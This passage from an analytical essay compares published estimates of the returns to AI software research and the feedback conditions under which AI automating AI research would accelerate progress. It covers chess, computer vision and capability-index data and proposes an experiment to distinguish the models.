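Most of the other published values come from Erdil and colleagues, who studied four fields of software besides chess. Tadepalli also lists estimates from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 essay for Epoch AI and Davidson and Houlden's 2025 report for Forethought. He gives the field and range for these estimates, but not the input, period or method.

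| Estimate | Output | Input | Period | Method | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Computing time saved | Tests per day | 2013–2024 | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Training compute saved | Authors of papers | 2012–2022 | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Training experience saved | Authors of papers | 2015–2019 | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
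| Erdil and colleagues, SAT solvers | Solving efficiency | Authors of papers | 1997–2018 | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | Solving efficiency | Authors of papers | 1998–2018 | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Tadepalli | Average of four efficiency rates | Laboratory staff | Mixed | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
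| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Software efficiency | – | – | – | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Software efficiency | – | – | – | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | Training efficiency | – | – | – | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The four Bayesian intervals cover 90%. The chess interval covers 95%, and Tadepalli worked it out from the published standard error.

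Estimates for computer vision show how much the choice of input contributes to the spread. Erdil and colleagues and Tadepalli use the same output figure, in which the compute needed halves every nine months. Erdil and colleagues get an r of 1.45 by dividing output growth by input growth, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 0.64 log points a year. Dividing the same output growth by the growth of laboratory staff gives 1.07.

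SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, have the highest r in the table, although their efficiency doubled only every two years. The number of authors in the field grew so slowly, by roughly 9% a year on the implied figures, that even modest progress looks like a high return. The two-year doubling time is a rough inference. Erdil and colleagues combined an abstract's report that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.

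Because each field has only one growth rate, the estimates also depend on assumptions made before seeing the data. Erdil and colleagues began with a very wide distribution for r, centred on 1, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. For linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within set limits, simple division gives 1.51, but the Bayesian median is 1.08. For SAT solvers, the estimate falls from 4.17 to 3.54. Some of the apparent agreement on values near 1 may therefore come from the method.

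The outputs also measure different kinds of efficiency. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the vision figure concerns the compute used in training, while the reinforcement-learning figure concerns how much experience a program needs to learn a task. The essay gives chess more weight than the other fields because the chess data are much better.

### The chess estimate

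Developers of the chess program Stockfish test proposed changes on a shared system called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as the research input, as a major contributor to the project had recommended. They had 255 observations of the program's progress between 2013 and 2024, which they converted from Elo ratings into computing time saved.

Their statistical version of the Jones law lets research effort produce random amounts of progress, including an occasional large jump. Otherwise the neural network that developers added in 2020 would have distorted the fit. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. These estimates are much more precise than those for American productivity because testing and efficiency did not rise in step, so they could separate the effect of more effort from the effect of growing difficulty.

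Erdil and colleagues checked in two ways whether testing influences progress at all. First, they used a statistical test, which rejected the hypothesis that λ is zero with a p-value of about 0.004. Second, they fitted the law to the first 80% of the data, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, and compared the predictions for the remaining 20%. The withheld data were about 16 times as probable with λ free as with λ fixed at zero. They chose the 80% cut so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. If the jump had been in the withheld data, the comparison would mostly have depended on how much each fitted version allowed for large jumps.

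This is decent evidence that effort matters, though Erdil and colleagues call it weaker than they would like. Developers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising, so progress may also affect effort. Separating the two effects would require a variable that influences progress only through the number of tests, and Erdil and colleagues did not find one. The number of tests on Fishtest is also a narrow measure of input, because it excludes research outside the project, which the neural-network methods behind the largest jump drew on.

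Erdil and colleagues did not fit the law directly to the ratings, but their results can be used to estimate what that fit would give. Because the rating behaves like a logarithm of efficiency, the difficulty exponent for a program rated 3,000 would be about 1 + 0.476 × 3,000/143, or 11. With λ still at 0.39, r would be 0.04.

Even that figure depends on the arbitrary zero point of the Elo scale. Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so subtracting 2,500 points from every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. The same program would then be rated 500, the exponent would be about 2.7, and r would be 0.15.

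A modeller can avoid this problem by measuring playing strength as odds. In the Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score ten times the opponent's. A gain of 100 points therefore multiplies the odds by 1.78 and efficiency by about 2.01. The odds scale roughly as efficiency to the power 0.82, so r becomes 0.68.

Douglas and Verstyuk also use chess ratings, which they divide by 400 and treat as a logarithm. If the logarithm has base ten, their measure is the odds. If it is natural, like the logarithms they take of papers and patents, the r implied by the Stockfish fit would be 0.29. The choice between computing time and playing strength can therefore change r by a factor of about three, even when both measures treat a rating as a logarithm.

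Computing time saved is the better choice for comparison with the other estimates, since most of them also count a saved resource. Its weakness is that points are converted to computing time at a constant rate, which assumes that doubling the computing time added as many points for the 2024 program as for the 2013 one. If a doubling added fewer points as the program approached perfect play, the later gains in efficiency were larger than recorded, and the fit probably overstates how quickly research was getting harder.

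### One production function and six outputs

Douglas and Verstyuk come closest to comparing several kinds of output directly. They set one production function against six series: yearly papers on AI, yearly patents, scores in language modelling and in image classification, chess ratings, and an index they built from many benchmarks. The function is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is the output and A is a productivity term, different from the A in the Jones law. K is the stock of computing power in the United States, calculated from investment in computers, the price of computing and depreciation. L is the number of people working as computer scientists and systems analysts.

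The benchmark index draws on Papers With Code, a website that recorded the best results on thousands of tests. Douglas and Verstyuk calculate it day by day:

1. For each pairing of a task and a dataset with a new best result, find the proportional improvement over the old one.
2. Average these improvements, giving more weight to pairings with more entries so far.
3. Multiply the average by the number of improvements that day, divided by the number of pairings that joined the database in the past year.
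4. Raise the index by the resulting percentage, and report its logarithm, scaled so that 2009 equals 1.

Suppose three records improve by an average of 10% on a day when 60 pairings have joined in the past year. The index rises by 0.5%, but it would have risen by 1% if only 30 had joined. New tests give researchers more records to break, but they also reduce the effect of each record on the index.

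The first step is sensitive to how a test reports its results. If a model raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, the improvement counts as 5.6% on a test that reports accuracy but 50% on a test that reports errors, because the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. The growth rate of the index therefore depends partly on whether benchmark designers choose to report accuracy or errors.

Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the full record, while the index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.20 for all six series. With computing power doubling every two years and labour and productivity constant, an α of 0.20 makes output double every ten years. This accounts for the growth in papers and patents, but not for faster-growing series such as the index.

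Douglas and Verstyuk took capital's exponent of 0.20 from official payroll statistics rather than estimating it from any of the outputs. In a competitive market, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that each input's share of income equals its exponent. Employees in scientific research and development received about 80% of the income their industry generated in 2017, which leaves about 20% for capital. For each output, Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the average level of A, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

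They assumed that the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is the same for all six measures, so their comparison doesn't show that it is. The curve explains 66% to 93% of the variation, depending on the series, but any rising curve will match a rising series to some extent. If they had let α vary and ignored changes in labour and productivity, α would have had to be about 0.7 to 0.8 for the benchmark index.

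A different input could also explain the faster growth. Douglas and Verstyuk cite research finding that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If the computing power devoted to AI research grew that fast, an α of 0.20 would make output double every 2.5 years, which matches the index. They note that this assumption would improve the fit for most of the measures but not for papers.

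The payroll method might give a different answer for AI laboratories, which spend far more on compute than most research organisations. Tadepalli cites a figure of about two-thirds for compute's share of research spending at AI companies. The method would then put α at about 0.67, and computing power that doubled every two years would double output every three years. The faster growth of the index has at least three possible explanations: a different response to compute, faster growth in the compute used for AI research, or a payroll share taken from the wrong industry.

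Papers and patents are yearly flows, while a benchmark score is the level that research has reached, so the two kinds of series would usually respond differently to more compute even if everybody agreed on how research works. The function also has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so α can't stand in for r.

### Estimating substitution without an output

Whitfill and Wu avoid the choice of output altogether, but their method estimates σ, the ease of replacing researchers with compute, and says nothing about r. They look at how companies changed their mix of inputs as compute became cheaper. They assume that a company first decides how much research to do and then finds the cheapest combination of staff H and research compute K that delivers it. The cheapest combination satisfies three steps:

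1. The last dollar spent on staff adds as much research as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the company could save money by shifting its spending.
2. With wages w, a compute price p and the constant-elasticity function, this means that [γ/(1−γ)] · (K/H)^(−1/σ) = p/w.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln[γ/(1−γ)].

The equation no longer includes the amount of research, so estimating σ doesn't require measuring it. σ is the slope in a regression of the log input ratio on the log price ratio. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies double compute per employee if σ is 1 and leave it unchanged if σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, implies that the same fall in price would raise compute per employee sixfold.

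The second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. An experiment can become more expensive even while chips get cheaper, because frontier models keep growing. In the data, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the regression must also include training compute as a variable, and σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18.

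Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ. It changed a great deal, which counts against the first estimate. The problem with the second estimate is that the number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption, because they set research compute at a third of training compute throughout. This also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the 98% of variation that the second version explains is not much evidence for it.

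The estimated effect of the price ratio may also include the effects of other changes. If researchers discovered, for reasons unrelated to price, that scaling up compute worked better than they had thought, companies would buy more compute per employee. If chips were getting cheaper at the same time, the regression would attribute the shift to price. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this kind of bias. Leaving out output data removes one source of disagreement, but the estimate still depends on what counts as an input and why companies changed their mix of inputs.

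### What the comparisons can't separate

The simplest problem is that the periods don't match. Tadepalli's count of laboratory staff starts in late 2022, but three of his four efficiency rates cover progress from 2012 to 2022 or 2023. The fourth covers April 2024 to November 2025. He acknowledges that the mismatch could affect his conclusions. If research staff grew half as fast in the 2010s as they did after 2022, matching the periods would double r for the three older measures, and an apparent difference between outputs could be due to the different decades they cover.

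The second difficulty is that the inputs have grown together. Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that, when two explanatory variables have correlation ρ, the effective number of observations for separating their effects shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). If the logarithms of staff and compute had a correlation of 0.95, ten annual observations would count as about one. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. When both improve steadily, the data can't show how much software would have improved if hardware had not.

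A modeller therefore has to decide which inputs to include before calculating r. Tadepalli reports several possible growth rates, and the table applies them to his average efficiency growth of 0.92. The last row adjusts his figures because the growth rate he quotes for experiment compute is for spending. In the price study he uses, a dollar bought about 30% more computing each year, so compute would have grown faster than spending.

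| Research input | Growth, log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Laboratory staff and spending on experiment compute | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Laboratory staff and amount of experiment compute | 1.33 | 0.69 |

The output is the same in every row, yet r varies more than sixfold. Tadepalli uses laboratory staff as his baseline because the compute in his model runs AI researchers, not experiments, and he treats 1.15 as the upper end of his range for input growth. This is consistent with his model, but past researchers ran experiments on a rapidly growing supply of chips, and a calculation that omits the chips attributes the chips' contribution to the researchers.

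## Whether progress feeds back into research in the units it is measured in

An estimate of r measures how much progress research effort produces. For AI research to accelerate on its own, progress must also increase research effort. Comparing r with 1 assumes that a 1% rise in A raises effective research input by exactly 1%.

The feedback elasticity, m, replaces this assumption with a number that someone has to estimate. It is the percentage rise in effective research input that a 1% rise in A causes when human staff and hardware stay fixed. If m is constant, the condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

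1. With people and chips fixed, research input depends only on A, so I = c · A^m, where c is a constant.
2. Substituting this into the Jones law gives g_A = θ · c^λ · A^(λm − β).
3. The growth rate of A rises with A when λm exceeds β. If β is positive, dividing both sides by β gives r · m > 1.

The usual test is the case where m = 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case that Whitfill and Wu consider, m equals labour's weight, 1−γ.

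In the imaginary history, where A is effective compute, r is 1.58. If m is 0.5, r · m is 0.79 and progress slows down. If m is 1.2, r · m is 1.90 and progress speeds up. With λ at 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 5% longer than the last in the first case and 18% less time in the second.

Unlike r, the product doesn't depend on which power of A the modeller chose. Suppose a second modeller uses B = A^κ:

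1. As with any power change, r becomes κr.
2. Since A = B^(1/κ), research input is c · B^(m/κ), so m becomes m/κ.
3. The product is κr · (m/κ), which is still r · m.

The table applies this to three measures from the imaginary history, starting from an m of 0.5 for effective compute.

| Output variable | r | m | r · m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Inverse of reducible loss | 0.08 | 10 | 0.79 |
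| Time horizon | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

Anyone who compared r with 1 would predict acceleration from two of these measures and a slowdown from the third. The product of r and m also stays the same when the input scale changes, since replacing I with I² halves r and doubles m.

The test works for A and its powers, but not for an index that behaves like a logarithm. If S = ln A, a 1% rise in S is a rise of about S% in A, so the local value of m is m · S, while the local difficulty exponent is 1 + βS. With λ at 0.5, β at 0.32 and m at 1, the product is about 1.6 when progress is measured in A. When progress is measured in S, the product is 0.66 at S = 2.3 and 1.48 at S = 57.6.

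### How better AI could add research effort

More efficient inference feeds back into research most directly. If AI systems did all the research and nothing else limited it, doubling the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run would double research input, so inference efficiency would have an m of 1. While research still depends on people and experiments, m is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, so m for inference efficiency would be about 0.1 at a laboratory that spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI models.

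Outsiders have almost no data on that share. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. An m estimated from older records could therefore be far too low today.

Better models can also do kinds of research that earlier ones couldn't, and this effect is harder to express as a number of extra researchers. If a model can't recognise a badly designed experiment, running a thousand copies of it may not help.

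Finally, progress can feed back into research through experiments. When training becomes more efficient, a lab can reach a given level of capability with less compute, so it can run more experiments at that level. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses nearly as much compute as the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number of informative experiments a lab can run on the same hardware.

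This link can determine the result. Tadepalli's growth rates imply an r of 0.80 if research input includes spending on experiment compute, which is about two-thirds of research spending in the figures he cites. Suppose those shares stay constant and the number of chips doesn't grow. If progress only multiplies AI researchers, m is one-third and r · m is 0.27. If it also proportionally reduces the compute every experiment needs, m is 1 and r · m is 0.80. A modeller who takes the r of 1.07 from staff alone and sets m to 1 ignores experiment compute both as a cause of past progress and as a limit on future progress.

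### Converting training efficiency into research effort

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine what would happen to software progress once AI could do all AI research. They begin with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. Progress accelerates if the next doubling takes three papers, which they can write in 1.5 months, but slows if it takes six, which would need three months.

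In this model m is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Suppose instead that doubling efficiency raised the output of papers by only 41% (m = 0.5). The three papers would then take 2.1 months, longer than the first two took. Progress would now slow down in the case where it had accelerated, although the number of papers each doubling requires has not changed.

For real AI systems, Forethought counts a capability improvement as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This sets m to 1 by definition, as long as cognitive output is all that research needs. The difficulty moves to estimating r, because nobody has a historical series for cognitive output. Most of the available data describe training efficiency, and Eth and Davidson convert them as follows:

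1. They argue that developers can turn training efficiency into capability by training what amounts to a larger model. They cite the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example, and contrast it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made an existing level of performance cheaper.
2. They start from estimates of r based on efficiency, such as 1.4 for image recognition.
3. They raise the estimate, perhaps by up to a factor of two, for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as post-training and faster running.
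4. They raise it again, plausibly by another factor of two, for capability gains that efficiency data miss. Their best guess is then an r of about 1 to 4.
5. They lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed, whereas past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments.

The direction of each adjustment is reasonable, but the sizes are rough judgements. A factor of two is slightly larger than the gap between the image-recognition estimate and the 0.8 for chess, so the conversion from efficiency to research effort matters as much as the choice between those two records. The final range still includes values on both sides of 1.

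Any part of an efficiency gain that a laboratory uses to shorten training is also unavailable for making its models more capable. In one of Forethought's examples, training efficiency rises 30-fold, and the developer uses a factor of three to shorten the training run and a factor of ten to make the model more powerful. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain goes into capability. Davidson and Houlden's report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, includes a version of their model in which some software progress goes toward shorter training runs. This may not always be necessary. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that gains in running efficiency and post-training could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch.

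In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems match top human researchers, a tenfold rise in effective compute could yield three improvements together: 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and better work from each copy. He describes the gain in quality as a 20-fold rise in rank among human professionals, such as from 1,000th best to 50th, but prefers to express it as about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession.

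Copies and speed together multiply the amount of labour by 3.75. For a tenfold rise in A, this gives an m of 0.57. To include quality, a modeller also needs to know how much more research a more capable researcher does. The table shows results for several invented values for this, using the r of 1.58 from the imaginary history.

| Output gain per standard deviation | Labour gained from 10 times the effective compute | m | r · m |
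|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75-fold | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 1.5-fold | 6.1-fold | 0.79 | 1.24 |
| 2-fold | 8.6-fold | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| 3-fold | 14-fold | 1.15 | 1.81 |

Even a modest value for quality raises the product above 1. But the table treats labour as the only research input. If experiments limit progress, every m in the table is too high.

Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work. Part of his evidence for the 1.2 figure is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Exam scores are a loose proxy for research output. He also notes that the best research scientists at AI companies seem much more productive than the median one, which suggests that extra ability would keep raising productivity, at least for a while. He is unsure whether this would hold far beyond the human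 range.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli argues that a single measure of research progress does not distinguish extra copies from new abilities. His model divides AI research into tasks. Efficiency is output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so rapid work on some can't fully make up for slow work on others. Two ceilings limit research input:

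- It can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. If a laboratory has 100 people and its chips can do the work of another 100, research input stays at or below 200 researchers, however many tasks AI can perform.
- It can't exceed L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of people and α is the share of tasks AI can do. With σ at 0.61, 100 people who still have to do half the tasks can't accomplish more than about 590 researchers would, however many AI systems help them. If people are needed for only a tenth of the tasks, the ceiling rises to about 37,000.

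Better efficiency raises the ceiling on total labour, and better capability raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks. In Tadepalli's equations, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η and the human-only share of tasks falls in proportion to A^(−μ). The labour ceiling therefore eventually grows as A^η and the human-only ceiling as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research input follows whichever grows more slowly, so in the long run m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). For r · m to exceed 1, both of these must hold:

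r · η > 1 (efficiency returns)

r · μ/(1−σ) > 1 (capability returns)

Progress in efficiency and progress in capability cannot compensate for each other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that only humans can do hold research back. A fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more and more tasks if capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not.

Tadepalli doesn't have to choose a unit for A to test these conditions, because each return is a ratio of observable growth rates. The efficiency return is his baseline r of 1.07. The capability return takes longer to calculate:

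1. The time horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023.
2. Software accounts for a share of 0.46, or 0.89 log points.
3. Tadepalli converts this into tasks using METR's record of how long people took on its test tasks. At lengths above four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon therefore takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do, and the human-only share shrinks by about 1.16 log points a year.
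4. Dividing by 1−σ, which is 0.39, and then by staff growth of 0.86 gives about 3.5, or 3.45 in his own calculation.

The unit of the horizon cancels too. If someone squared every horizon, its growth rate would double, but the exponent of 1.31 would halve.

The capability return of 3.45 depends on an exponent that Tadepalli fitted to only the 15 timed tasks longer than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour gives an exponent of 0.52, which would reduce the return to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, the bottom of his range, would reduce the return by about as much, and both changes together would reduce it to 0.5. METR also chose its tasks for testing, whereas the model requires the lengths of tasks in real AI research. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only aggregate shares.

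Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of input values from his ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He states that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Different ranges would give a different percentage. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

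Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments are an essential complement to the tasks he includes, adding them as another condition could only lower the 49%. He also leaves out the possibility of AI with much better research judgement than any person. The model counts better-than-human work on a task only as greater efficiency, and it would treat the gain in quality that Greenblatt describes the same way. Including it as a gain in quality could make an explosion more likely.

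### Multiplying the elasticities around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues keep capability as a single number and split m into two links. Better algorithms raise capability, and greater capability raises research effort. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives their condition:

r · (effort's elasticity to capability) · (capability's elasticity to efficiency) > 1

Because they measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, effort's elasticity to capability is approximately the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. The threshold follows from two estimates:

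1. They set r at 1, on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both tripled each year.
2. They put capability's elasticity to efficiency at about 6.5, which means that the index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or 2.7.
3. Effort per point must therefore exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), which is 0.154, or about 15%.

For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this calibration, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

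To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that the productivity gain from AI was roughly nil for the earlier model and fourfold for the later one, a figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. This is 0.087 in the logarithmic terms used for the threshold, so m is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. If r is 1, r · m is also 0.56. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency then adds about 4.5 index points and raises research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed to sustain the current growth rate.

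The scale of the index does not affect this result. If capability were the exponential of one-tenth of the index, its elasticity with respect to efficiency would fall tenfold, to 0.65, but the elasticity of effort with respect to capability would be ten times as large, so the product of the two would stay the same.

The other factors can also change together. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate a weaker effect of compute on capability, equivalent to about 3.8 points on the published index instead of 6.5, and faster algorithmic progress, at 6-fold a year. With research input still tripling each year, r would be 1.6 and m would be 0.33. Their product would be 0.54, almost the same as before, because software adds about seven index points a year under both sets of estimates.

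This agreement disappears if a modeller mixes sources. Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter that algorithms improve 10-fold a year, which would make r about 2.1. Combining that with an effect of 6.5 points would put the product at 1.18 and indicate acceleration. But it would also attribute 15 index points a year to software, more than the total rise of about 13 a year in Ho, Denain and colleagues' data. A modeller who takes r and m from different sources should therefore check that together they reproduce the observed growth in capability.

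The 9% is the weakest number. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate, and it measures staff productivity rather than the whole research effort. If staff accounted for half of research input, a fourfold gain in their work would only double the total, or raise it by 4.4% per point. But the 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so it may understate the recent gain. If effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

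Their other method for estimating the link provides a check. It takes the percentage increase in copies of a model that would be as valuable as one more index point, then multiplies it by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Estimates from 2023 suggest that this increase is roughly 15% to 30%. Even at 30%, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold.

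Better algorithms might also stop raising capability if compute stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further algorithmic progress has no effect on capability, so m is zero and no value of r can produce acceleration. They don't present this as a description of current AI.

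### Progress that helps research but little else

The feedback loop depends only on abilities that are useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate, especially on tasks with easily checked results, while much of the economy changed at its usual pace.

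This makes estimates of m from a broad index uncertain. If a laboratory trained a model intensively on AI engineering, its research effort might rise by 20% while the index rose by half a point. The apparent gain of about 40% per point wouldn't apply to a later model that improved mainly at law or medicine. A direct test of research ability might be a better intermediate measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Using this comparison would still require converting wins into research effort.

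Even within AI research, AI may speed up only some of the work. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages that use 50 units of compute each, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement there cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. However far the second stage improves, the overall gain can't exceed twofold. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as a growth spurt. Measured m could be high during the spurt, and a modeller who extrapolated it would expect the acceleration to continue, though it would soon stall.

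### An experiment that could separate the two models

Both papers put the basic return to research close to 1, express the condition in ratios that don't depend on the unit of A, and describe the existing data as too weak for a confident forecast. Their figures of 0.56 and 1.07 also conflict less than they seem to, because the figures refer to different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop over the recent past, when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli calculates the value his model approaches as AI takes on an ever larger share of the tasks. The product could be 0.56 today and rise above 1 later.

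Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli disagree about how cheaper inference and better capability combine. In an appendix, Cunningham et al. add a feedback loop through inference efficiency, whose strength adds to that of the main loop. If the main loop had a strength of 0.7 and the inference loop 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. In Tadepalli's model, an efficiency return of 0.7 rules out an explosion even if the capability return is 10. A strong loop can therefore make up for a weak one in the appendix but not in Tadepalli's model, although the two models' quantities don't correspond exactly.

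A laboratory could test this with research teams that have equal staff and equal budgets for experiments. Each team would get either an older or a newer model, and either a normal or a tenfold budget for running it. Suppose the larger budget alone raises output by 20% and the newer model alone raises it by 30%. If copies and capability substitute for each other at a constant rate, having both should raise output by about 56% (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A much larger joint gain would suggest that the older model had run out of tasks it could do, while extra copies of the newer one still had useful work. Testing several budgets would show whether output levels off with each model, and whether it levels off higher with the newer one, as Tadepalli's ceilings imply.

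In METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This is early evidence consistent with a ceiling, though the agents' curve comes from a single run on one optimisation problem. Repeating the run with successive models would show whether more capable models have a higher ceiling, and also varying the experiment budget would test the effect of the input that Tadepalli leaves out.
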